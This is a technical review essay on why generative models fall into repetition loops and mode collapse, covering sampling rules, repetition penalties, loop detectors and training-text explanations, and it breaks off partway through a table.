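# Repetition loops and mode collapse in generative models: their causes and what they reveal about ability

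## What loops and mode collapse look like, and how they are measured

Generative models learn from a large body of text or images and then produce new text or images of the same kind. Two of their common failures make their output less varied. In a repetition loop, a language model repeats the same stretch of text within one answer, often until it reaches its length limit. In mode collapse, a language model or image generator returns nearly the same output every time someone makes the same open-ended request.

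*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a loop in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. The model was asked to list all 88 modern constellations alphabetically, using only their Latin names. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all Volans. With the model's optional reasoning step switched off, seven of eight runs looped on this prompt. Volans does follow Virgo in the alphabetical list, but at number 87, so the model had reached the end of the alphabet about forty names too early.

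### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule or sampler, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or the text reaches the generation cap, a length limit that the operator sets.

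*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's next-token probabilities for a line of fantasy prose that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". The most likely tokens are "was" at 70.3 percent, "lasted" at 9.5, "between" at 6.2 and "left" at 4.5. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "was", so the same prompt produces the same text every time, barring small numerical differences between runs.

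Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts the odds before the draw. The sampler divides every logit z by the temperature T, so that token v gets the probability

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T).

A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 1, "was" is 7.4 times as likely as "lasted". At T = 3, the ratio falls to its cube root, 1.95, and the two tokens have probabilities of 11.9 and 6.1 percent. At T = 0.5, the ratio is squared, to about 55. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is therefore also called "temperature 0". La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts the usual defaults between 0.6 and 1.0.

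Most samplers also discard improbable tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the battle sentence, setting p to 0.9 keeps the four tokens above, which sum to 90.5 percent. When the model is nearly certain, the set can shrink to a single token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which the older model GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is". With p at 0.95, top-p discards every other token, even though "My name was" is also good English.

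Min-p drops any candidate token whose probability falls below a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the fraction is one tenth. If the top token has probability 0.8, the cut-off is 0.08. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the cut-off is 0.005, so many more candidates remain.

The order in which a sampler applies temperature and truncation can change which words it can choose. In Nguyen and colleagues' other example, a sentence about rainbows, "light" has a probability of 98.3 percent. Applying top-p at 0.9 before temperature leaves only "light". If a temperature of 3 is applied first, "light" falls to 34.4 percent, and top-p also keeps "water", "moisture" and many other words. As La Rosa notes, the widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default, so two groups that report the same temperature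 and the same p may have run different samplers. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how widely probability is spread across tokens. Two tokens at 50 percent each give 1 bit, while a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.08 bits. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that entropy drops towards zero when a loop sets in.

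### What counts as a loop

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) formally defines a cycle. An output cycles with length n if, from some position s onwards, w(t) = w(t + n) for every t, where w(t) is the token at position t. In "yes no maybe no maybe no maybe", s is 2 and n is 2. Real outputs are finite, so in practice the equality has to hold up to the last token.

An output can fit this definition and still be correct. For example, 1/7 to sixty decimal places is 142857 repeated ten times after the decimal point.

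It also misses the list of constellations, because the line number changes at every entry and no stretch of tokens repeats exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore distinguish tight loops, which repeat a short phrase word for word, from soft loops, in which the list format continues but the entries converge on one answer.

Another kind of loop appears mainly in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain can repeat the same idea in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, working on a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model keeps explaining, in different words, that the two letters of a word are in alphabetical order, and ends by repeating almost the same sentence without stopping.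 Duan and colleagues also report that models start repeating the meaning before they repeat the wording.

Researchers use "doom loop" to mean different things. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a post by Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, uses it for a span that repeats verbatim until the context window is full. Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for endless self-correction, which often never repeats verbatim. The two groups' doom-loop rates therefore can't be compared directly.

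Stuck generation is a broader category than looping. It covers any output that reaches the generation cap, or stops, without giving an answer. A long-winded model with a tight cap can get stuck without looping, so counting capped outputs is a poor way to count loops. La Rosa had another AI model label a sample of 152 outputs. Among the capped outputs from Llama-3.1-8B in that sample, all those produced at temperature 0.7 were coherent text cut short, and all those produced at 1.3 were degenerate. OLMo-3-7B, a wordier model, hit the 1,024-token cap on 47 percent of its attempts at one multiple-choice test at temperature 0.7.

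### Detecting loops

Whether an output counts as looping depends on the detector's rule. Pipis and colleagues mark an output as looping if any span of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times anywhere in it. Lazaridis and colleagues look only at the end of the output, and define a tight loop as an exact period of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times there.

Suppose an output ends with "Wait, let me check again." six times in a row. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the sentence has 7 tokens and the whole run has 42. The end-of-output rule flags the run, with a period of 7 and six repeats, but the span rule does not. A 30-token window fits into 42 tokens at only 13 starting points, and because the text recurs every 7 tokens, no window appears more than twice. The sentence would have to occur 24 times in a row for any 30-token span to appear 20 times.

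If the output instead repeats the sentence 24 times, recovers, and closes with "The answer is 12," the results are reversed. The span rule flags the output, and the end-of-output rule passes it because it ends cleanly. The end-of-output rule is better for measuring how often a model fails to finish, but a study of how repetition starts needs the span rule, since checking only the ending would miss a real case.

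Neither rule catches the constellation list, because the changing numbers break up every span and every period. Lazaridis and colleagues add a test for such lists, which looks for at least four consecutive lines that are identical after the list markers are removed.

*ShortOPD* (2026), a paper on repairing models after some of their weights are removed, detects loops by comparing each token with the one p positions earlier, so a final cycle that the cap cuts in half still counts. *LoopGuard* (2026) combines a test of how far the text compresses with a check that fewer than 20 percent of its tokens are distinct. The six-sentence run above has 7 distinct tokens out of 42, or 17 percent. But this share falls as any text gets longer, so the threshold only suits outputs of roughly the length it was designed for.

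Detectors can disagree widely on real outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues ran their own detector and Liquid AI's, which looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, on the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's flagged 181 and their own flagged 74. But Liquid AI's detector flagged fewer on 81 other outputs, mostly from list-making prompts, that human readers also checked. The readers found repetition in 44 of them. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector caught 36 of the 44 with five false alarms, and Liquid AI's caught 26 with one. Each detector catches forms of repetition that the other misses, and nobody has labelled the 400 Qwen outputs by hand, so the number that contain repetition is unknown.

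The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking of models. With greedy decoding and the strict 30-token rule, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 30 percent of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers to competition mathematics and in 37 percent of those from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much larger reasoning model. With a looser rule, which flags any 10-token span that appears ten times, the rates rise to 84 and 64 percent, and the smaller model looks worse. When the team read the outputs that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that reused an algebraic expression for good reason. Small changes to the strict rule moved the rates by only a few percentage points. The strict rule is safer for long mathematical reasoning, but any loop rate means little unless the detection rule is reported with it.

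### Mode collapse

All of these detectors examine one output at a time, so they cannot detect mode collapse. A model shows mode collapse when its outputs across many samples cover far fewer of the valid possibilities than the target distribution does. The "modes" are the peaks of that distribution. If a model is asked 100 times to name a constellation and answers Orion 90 times and Lyra 10 times, every answer is correct and none contains a loop, but together the answers cover only one or two of the modes.

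A model can also loop without complete mode collapse, so that each output is badly repetitive but the set of outputs still has some variety. After Lazaridis and colleagues disabled three neurons in Gemma 4 E2B, four runs on the constellation prompt still looped, but different runs settled on different names.

Entropy can also measure variety across samples when it is computed over whole answers instead of next tokens. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which ecologists also use to count species. A model that named all 88 constellations equally often would score 88. The 90-to-10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and scores about 1.4.

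This measure understates variety in small samples. Even a model that chose evenly among the 88 names would produce only about 60 of them in 100 draws. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer, so the test is informative only under sampling. For stories or pictures, someone must first decide when two outputs count as the same. Interpreting the score also requires a target. A question with one right answer should score 1, but for an open request it is unclear whether the target should be an even spread or the mix that people would give, which presumably also favours Orion.

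Model collapse, despite the similar name, is the decline of successive models when each generation trains on text or images that earlier models produced. Loops and mode collapse are failures in a single model's output and can occur without such a chain of training.

Researchers disagree about the causes. For loops, some blame the decoding rule, while others blame repetition in the training text, circuits inside the network that copy earlier text, or steps the model failed to learn. For mode collapse in language models, the main suspected cause is post-training, the stage that follows the first pass over general text and often relies on human preferences. In image models, the suspected causes are guidance, a setting that makes samples follow the prompt more closely, and distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate another. Some accounts involve several causes. Liquid AI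 describes three mechanisms that work together, and Mahaut and Franzon argue that different mechanisms can sustain the same repeated text.

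## The view that the decoding rule is at fault

Some researchers blame loops on the decoding rule. The strongest version of their view is that the model's probabilities are sound and that it is a mistake to look for the most probable text at all.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about eleven million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 10²⁸ sequences contain exactly 60 heads, so 100 flips give 60 heads about 8 percent of the time and almost never give 100. Someone who knew the coin's probabilities exactly but always predicted the most likely sequence would never predict tails. On this view, greedy decoding makes the same mistake with text.

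### Human writing is not the most probable writing

The classic evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and compared the results with human writing. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row.

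They also measured perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. A perplexity of 12 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. In the table, beam search extends several partial texts side by side and keeps the most probable ones, and pure sampling draws from the model's full distribution at temperature 1.

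| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The model assigned far higher probability to the text produced by greedy decoding and beam search than to human writing, so searching better for probable text would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the gap is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep using words that a reader could not have guessed.

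The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that the probabilities are sound. Pure sampling almost never looped, but its text was nearly twice as surprising as human text and often made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. They introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, to cut that tail off. They therefore held that the model is reliable only about likely tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave the cut a theoretical basis by proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the sampler draws has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

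Meister and colleagues based a sampler on the coin argument. Locally typical sampling computes the entropy, or average surprise, of the next-token distribution and keeps the tokens whose surprise, −log₂ p, is closest to it. In story writing, where human text had a repetition score of 0.28, their method scored 0.30 or 0.31 depending on its setting. Top-p scored 0.35 at a threshold of 0.9 but 0.30 at 0.95, so on stories a looser threshold reduced repetition as much as the new method did. Meister and colleagues also note that when entropy is low, their rule keeps the same tokens as top-p. Entropy falls towards zero in a loop, so their rule is no more likely than top-p to end one.

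### The empty translation

Machine translation produced a more extreme example. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute a model's most probable translation exactly. Each added token can only lower a sentence's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and for 51.8 percent of them the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary beam search scored 30.3, but only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

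Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, because a good translator would not rank the empty string above every real translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the top-ranked output reveals little about the distribution as a whole. They drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. The empty string appeared at least once for 2.8 to 33.3 percent of sentences, depending on the language pair, and in those cases it appeared an average of 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. The samples also resembled human translations in length and word use, while beam search outputs differed from them.

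Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty string resembles none of the others, so the method does not choose it. With 30 samples per sentence, the method beat beam search by 26.0 to 24.3 on METEOR, another overlap score, on test sentences for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce. For German, where data were plentiful, it lost by 34.4 to 37.1. A single random sample did worse than beam search in every case, although the samples do contain good translations.

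Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model can have a useless top-ranked output. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten junk strings instead. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each junk string has probability ε/10. A junk string becomes the most probable output once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is junk, the top-ranked output is therefore junk, although sampling would produce junk only about once in a trillion draws. If a sentence had only 20 good translations, junk would have to make up more than a third of the data to rank first.

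The argument correctly predicts that the problem is worst for open-ended requests. The most probable reply from LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts, and the exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer. Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model and a story model for the most probable output of a fixed length, and they nearly always got fluent text when that length allowed a full sentence. They could run this search only up to 12 tokens, so the results don't show whether loops would appear in longer texts.

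They also describe noise that hurts sampling. If each word in a set of 100-word stories has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a model that learns this perfectly will make about ten mistakes per story when sampled, but its most probable story will have none. Neither sampling nor choosing the most probable output is right for every kind of noise.

These results explain why the most probable whole text can be empty or dull. They explain loops less directly, because no common sampler searches for the most probable whole text. Greedy decoding picks only the most probable next token at each step, and it produced no empty translations in Stahlberg and Byrne's test. An explanation of loops has to show how they arise from choosing one token at a time.

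### How truncation removes the way out

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate the chance of leaving a loop that is already under way under each sampler. As long as the loop continues, the text so far is known to consist of the opening, n copies of the repeated unit, and part of the next copy, so the next loop token has a definite probability at every position. Researchers can get these probabilities by feeding the repeated text to the model, without waiting for it to loop.

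Suppose the unit has L tokens, and the sampler gives them probabilities q₁ to q_L after n copies. The probability of one more complete copy is

Q_n = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L,

and the probability of at least m more copies is Q_n × Q_(n+1) × … × Q_(n+m−1).

If a loop has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance Q of one more copy under pure sampling is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If Q stays the same, the average number of further copies is Q + Q² + Q³ + … = Q/(1 − Q), or about 9.5. Fewer than 1 percent of such loops would last another 50 copies.

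Now apply top-p with a threshold of 0.9. The loop token reaches the threshold by itself, so the sampler discards every other token and rescales 0.99 to 1. The same thing happens at all ten positions, and the loop never ends. Chen and Wang call a position locked when the sampler leaves the loop token as the only candidate. The conditions differ by sampler:

- Greedy decoding locks a position if the loop token is more probable than its strongest rival.
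- Top-p, with a threshold above one half, locks it if the loop token's probability is at least the threshold.
- Min-p locks it if the strongest rival falls below the chosen fraction of the loop token's probability.
- Pure sampling never locks it, because every token keeps some probability.

The following cases apply these conditions to some made-up probabilities.

| Loop token | Strongest rival | Greedy | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
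|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | locked | open | open |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | locked | open | locked |
| 0.905 | 0.095 | locked | locked | open |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | locked | locked | locked |

Sampling eventually ends a loop if even one position keeps more than one candidate token. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token loop each have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth has 0.85, with a rival at 0.10. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both candidates at the tenth position and rescales the loop token's probability to 0.895, so the loop repeats another 8.5 times on average. Pure sampling would end it sooner, after about 3.5 repeats, because it also leaves a small chance of leaving the loop at each of the other nine positions.

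Temperature also affects which positions lock, but only if the sampler applies it before truncating. llama.cpp truncates first, while the widely used Transformers library from Hugging Face applies temperature first. In Transformers, at a temperature of 0.7, a loop token is certain to lock under top-p 0.9 once its probability reaches only about 0.82.

Chen and Wang tested how often real models meet these conditions, using eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 200 consecutive copies of each of 150 units, mostly sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia. They counted a unit as locked if every position was locked throughout the last ten copies. Top-p at 0.9 locked 71 to 100 percent of units and min-p at 0.1 locked 85 to 100 percent, depending on the model, while pure sampling locked none. Because the probability of repeating a span rises as the copies accumulate,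 half of the sentences were locked at every position only after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

The researchers wrote these repetitions into the context themselves, so the percentages measure how hard a loop is to leave but not how often a model would start one.

### Why some repetition penalties fail

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting d from the loop token's logit divides its odds against unpenalized tokens by e^d. Top-p at 0.9 locks a position when the loop token's odds are 9 to 1 or more. In the 0.99 example, a penalty of 1 lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 36 to 1, and a penalty of 2 lowers them to 13 to 1, so the position stays locked. A penalty of 3 lowers them to 5 to 1, which unlocks it.

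But the odds rarely stay at 99 to 1. After 200 copies, the typical odds in the eleven models ranged from about 400 to 1 up to 66 million to 1, too high for any fixed penalty of ordinary size to offset.

A presence penalty is fixed in this way, since it subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence, so it grows with every copy. At 0.5 per occurrence, it would open the 0.99 loop after five copies. But many programs count only recent tokens, and llama.cpp counts the last 64 by default. A token that occurs once in a 10-token loop can appear at most seven times in that window, which caps the penalty at 3.5. The position locks again once the odds pass about 300 to 1.

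Chen and Wang's measurements follow this division between capped and growing penalties.

| Penalty added to top-p 0.9 | Units still locked, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Frequency, whole context | 0% |
| DRY | 0–2% |

The low ends of the second, third and fourth rows all come from one model, Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77 percent of units locked.

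The multiplicative penalty, which most programs call the repetition penalty, is also flawed because its effect depends on where zero falls on the logit scale. That position is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. The penalty divides a seen token's logit by a setting θ if the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. Suppose θ is 1.3, a seen token has a logit of 10, and an unseen token has a logit of 8. The penalty lowers the seen token's logit to 7.7, making it less likely than the unseen token. If the logits are instead 2 and 0, the relative odds before the penalty are the same, but the seen token's logit drops only to 1.5, so it remains the more likely of the two.

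Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, ran five models twice with the repetition penalty θ at 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The paired outputs were identical without the penalty, but with it 58 to 96 percent of the tokens differed, mostly because an early difference changed the text that followed. The same setting therefore has a different strength in each model.

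Hollows also tried applying the penalty to log-probabilities, which removes the dependence on the zero point because their zero is fixed. This version raises a seen token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. But it barely lowers the probability of a nearly certain token, since 0.99 to the power 1.3 is 0.987. On six of seven models, the original penalty at θ = 1.3 suppressed repetition more than the corrected one did at any setting he tried, up to 10.

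### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. Suppose each word is one token, and a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" has now reached "the cat sat on the" again. The last five tokens match the earlier passage, and "mat" would extend the match, so DRY lowers the logit of "mat" and leaves other words alone. With the default settings, a match of n tokens lowers the logit by 0.8 × 1.75^(n−2) once n is at least 2, which is 4.3 for five tokens and 70 for ten.

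Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. DRY cut this rate from 12.4 to 6.5 percent, while the multiplicative penalty cut it to 8.3 percent and the presence penalty to 11.2 percent. A control that disturbed the logits equally often but ignored matching sequences had almost no effect.

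Chat transcripts and data files must repeat some sequences, such as speaker names and field labels. DRY therefore stops matching at certain characters, called sequence breakers. The defaults are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. Weidmann and colleagues found that without breakers, DRY wrongly penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often as with them.

The breakers also limit the penalty on any loop that contains one, because the match length resets to zero each time the text passes a breaker. Let g be the longest run of tokens in the loop without a breaker. Chen and Wang prove that for g of 3 or more, the penalty cannot exceed 0.8 × 1.75^(g−3), however many times the loop repeats. At g = 6 the cap is 4.3, and top-p at 0.9 locks the loop again once the odds reach about 650 to 1 at every position. At g = 8 the cap is 13.1, and the odds would have to reach about 4.5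 million to 1.

They tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens in 40 sentences per model. Of the units that locked under top-p, 61 percent stayed locked under DRY at g = 6 and 0.2 percent at g = 8. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked under DRY. The same limit appeared in text that six models generated freely, where 199 loops survived DRY, all with a g of 7 or less.

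Chen and Wang then added a second penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, regardless of breakers. They asked five models for structured output, such as tables, lists and JSON. Of 1,800 outputs, 319 looped to the length limit with the default samplers and 150 with DRY. With the count penalty added to DRY, none did. Some loops still began but soon ended. This is good evidence that the sampler determines how long a loop lasts.

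### What the penalties cost

Repetition penalties apply to repetition that the task requires as well as to loops. JSON, for example, uses the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter coding model fill in 200 real JSON formats. Without a penalty, 97 percent of its outputs were valid. With the multiplicative penalty at 1.1, the default in the program Ollama, 95.5 percent were valid. At 1.3, only 23 percent were. Weidmann and colleagues found that blocking repeated sequences outright lowered Llama-3-70B's scores by more than ten percentage points on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

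They found no comparable loss from DRY and recommended leaving it on. But when Chen and Wang tested two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on school and competition mathematics, DRY lowered accuracy by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. Qwen's accuracy on the competition problems fell the most, from 83.0 to 68.8 percent. Derivations repeat expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalises this repetition. On one problem, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer.

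The two groups also used different look-back lengths, but when Chen and Wang matched the shorter one, Qwen still scored 9.2 points below its default score. DRY may well be harmless on a 70-billion-parameter model solving easier problems, but that is little help to users of small models, which loop more and so need DRY more.

When Chen and Wang used their count penalty without DRY's penalty, accuracy returned to the default level, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the limit. However, four of the five models listed fewer distinct items than with DRY.

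DRY does the most harm when the task requires exact repetition. When asked to copy a sentence several times or repeat a chorus, the two models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time by default and about 10 percent of the time with DRY. In tasks where every record had to include the same long note, the models put extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match, and every output scored zero.

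### Loops that never lock

The main difficulty for this view comes from Chen and Wang's own experiments. They ran the structured prompts at a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, so no position could lock. Of 360 outputs from each model, 53 from Qwen3-4B and 40 from Llama-3.1-8B still looped to the 3,000-token limit. With the default samplers, which truncate, the counts were 59 and 54. Locks therefore account for a small part of the looping in Qwen and perhaps a quarter of it in Llama.

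The survival formula shows how this can happen. In the 10-token loop, suppose that a single rival token has the remaining 1 percent of the probability at each position. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 increases the odds of continuing the loop from 99:1 to about 2,100:1, which is 99 to the power 1/0.6. The loop now lasts another 211 copies on average instead of 9.5. About a quarter of such loops would still be running after 3,000 tokens, even though the model could sample the rival token at every step.

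A defender of the view can answer that temperature is part of the decoding rule. At temperature 1 with no truncation, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises users to keep the temperature at its default of 1.0 because lower settings may cause looping. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports on his blog, citing Google's migration guide, that two of Google's later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a user sends.

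But ending the loops did not always improve the answers. With pure sampling, the share of outputs that contained at least 90 percent of the requested items fell from 53 to 23 percent for Llama and rose from 15 to 21 percent for Qwen. Pure sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, yet 24 of Qwen's outputs still looped to the limit, so in those cases the probabilities themselves sustained the loop.

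Loop rates also differ between models under the same decoding rule. At a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, Gemma-2-9B looped until the length limit on 1 of 360 structured outputs, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so on 119. The type of request matters too. With its default sampler, Qwen3-4B looped on 21 percent of structured prompts and no prose prompts. Low temperature and truncation can raise an already high probability of repetition to nearly or exactly 1, but that high probability comes from the model and the text it is continuing.

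## The view that the training text is at fault

Language models learn their probabilities from text, so some researchers trace loops to the training text. People often repeat words and phrases when they write, mostly for good reasons. On this view, a model learns this pattern and repeats more than people do.

### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, modelled text as a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. They define a word's inflow as the summed probability of reaching it from all other words:

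inflow(w) = Σ_v p(w | v).

If many words lead to w, text that leaves w soon returns to it and can take the same route again.

If a language has three words, "and", "salt" and "pepper", and each is followed by either of the other two with probability 0.5, every word has an inflow of 1. Starting from "and", the chance of making the same two-step trip twice, as in "and salt and salt and" or "and pepper and pepper and", is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.125. If "salt" and "pepper" are instead followed by "and" with probability 0.9 and by each other with probability 0.1, the inflow of "and" rises to 1.8 and the chance of a repeated trip to 2 × (0.5 × 0.9)² = 0.405.

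For a full vocabulary, Fu and colleagues add up cycles of every length k:

R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / s^k.

B is the table of transition probabilities, and s is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's chance of recurring exactly 2k steps later, which is long enough for two trips round a k-step cycle. R is a score rather than a probability, and in the example it rises from 1.29 to 1.69. Greedy decoding leaves each word only one successor, so s is 1 and R can grow without limit. Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on R that rises with inflow, so higher inflow allows more repetition but does not guarantee it.

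They blame high inflow rather than high frequency. The two differ because inflow counts every preceding word equally, however rare it is. A word that always follows each of 100 rare words has an inflow of at least 100, even if the word itself is uncommon.

Their remedy merges high-inflow pairs into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one unit. They tested it on a model trained on Wikipedia and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a repeated pair. Without merging, the share was 92 percent with greedy decoding and 32 to 41 percent with temperature, top-k or top-p sampling. With merging and sampling, it was 29 percent, a modest improvement over sampling alone. The statement that a battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom still appears four times in their sample from the improved model.

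A Markov chain is also a poor model of a loop. Under greedy decoding it must end in a cycle whatever the inflows are, because the first word to recur leads to the same successors as before. Its probabilities also stay fixed, whereas Chen and Wang found that the probability of repeating a sentence rises as copies accumulate. Fu and colleagues extend their own result to models with a longer memory, but only if the effect of that memory is small and averages out to zero, which a steady rise does not.

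### Training on text sorted by repetition

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of the training text directly. It measured repetition as the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, three of them distinct, so it scores 25 percent. A 128-token output that enters a ten-token loop halfway through scores about 42 percent.

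They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted each by this score. They then split each collection into six parts of equal word count and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding.

Sorting by repetition also sorts by subject and style, so some other difference between the parts could explain the correlation. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on whole collections. During training, they gave each repeated word pair a 60 percent chance of being hidden from the model's attention layers, which draw on earlier words. In a control, they hid the same number of words chosen at random. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs in greedy output.

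| Training | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

This is strong evidence that learning from repetition contributes to loops, since the control rules out loss of context alone as the main reason. But the method left the text unchanged. The model still had to predict every word, including the repeated ones, and only lost access to earlier occurrences. The result therefore supports the view that copying circuits cause loops as much as the view that the text does.

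The bottom row raises another difficulty for this view. Human text had repetition rates of 3 to 5 percent, while models given ordinary training had rates 13 to 19 times as high. A model that only reproduced the habits of its training text would not repeat itself so much more than people do. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large's full distribution, it looped no more often than human writers. The training text may supply the tendency to repeat, but greedy decoding greatly magnifies it.

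Hiding repeated words also made the Wikipedia model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated pairs to find out why. About half were grammatical, such as pairs containing "of" or "the". A quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of", and a quarter concerned the topic, such as the name of a species in an article about it. The topic words were the only ones the model predicted with noticeably lower probability when their earlier occurrence was hidden. Models seem to learn to repeat because an article that has mentioned an unusual name is likely to mention it again.

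### Whether the rival explanations reduce to this one

Li and colleagues go further and argue that several other remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training data. To test this, they applied each remedy only to repeated words and compared the results with applying it to a random subset of words of the same size. The remedies included Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs and ScaleGrad, which favours words that have not yet appeared in the text. ScaleGrad is based on the view that the standard training objective, maximising the probability of each next word, is at fault.

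| Remedy, on Wikipedia text | Share of training words affected | Duplicate pairs in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
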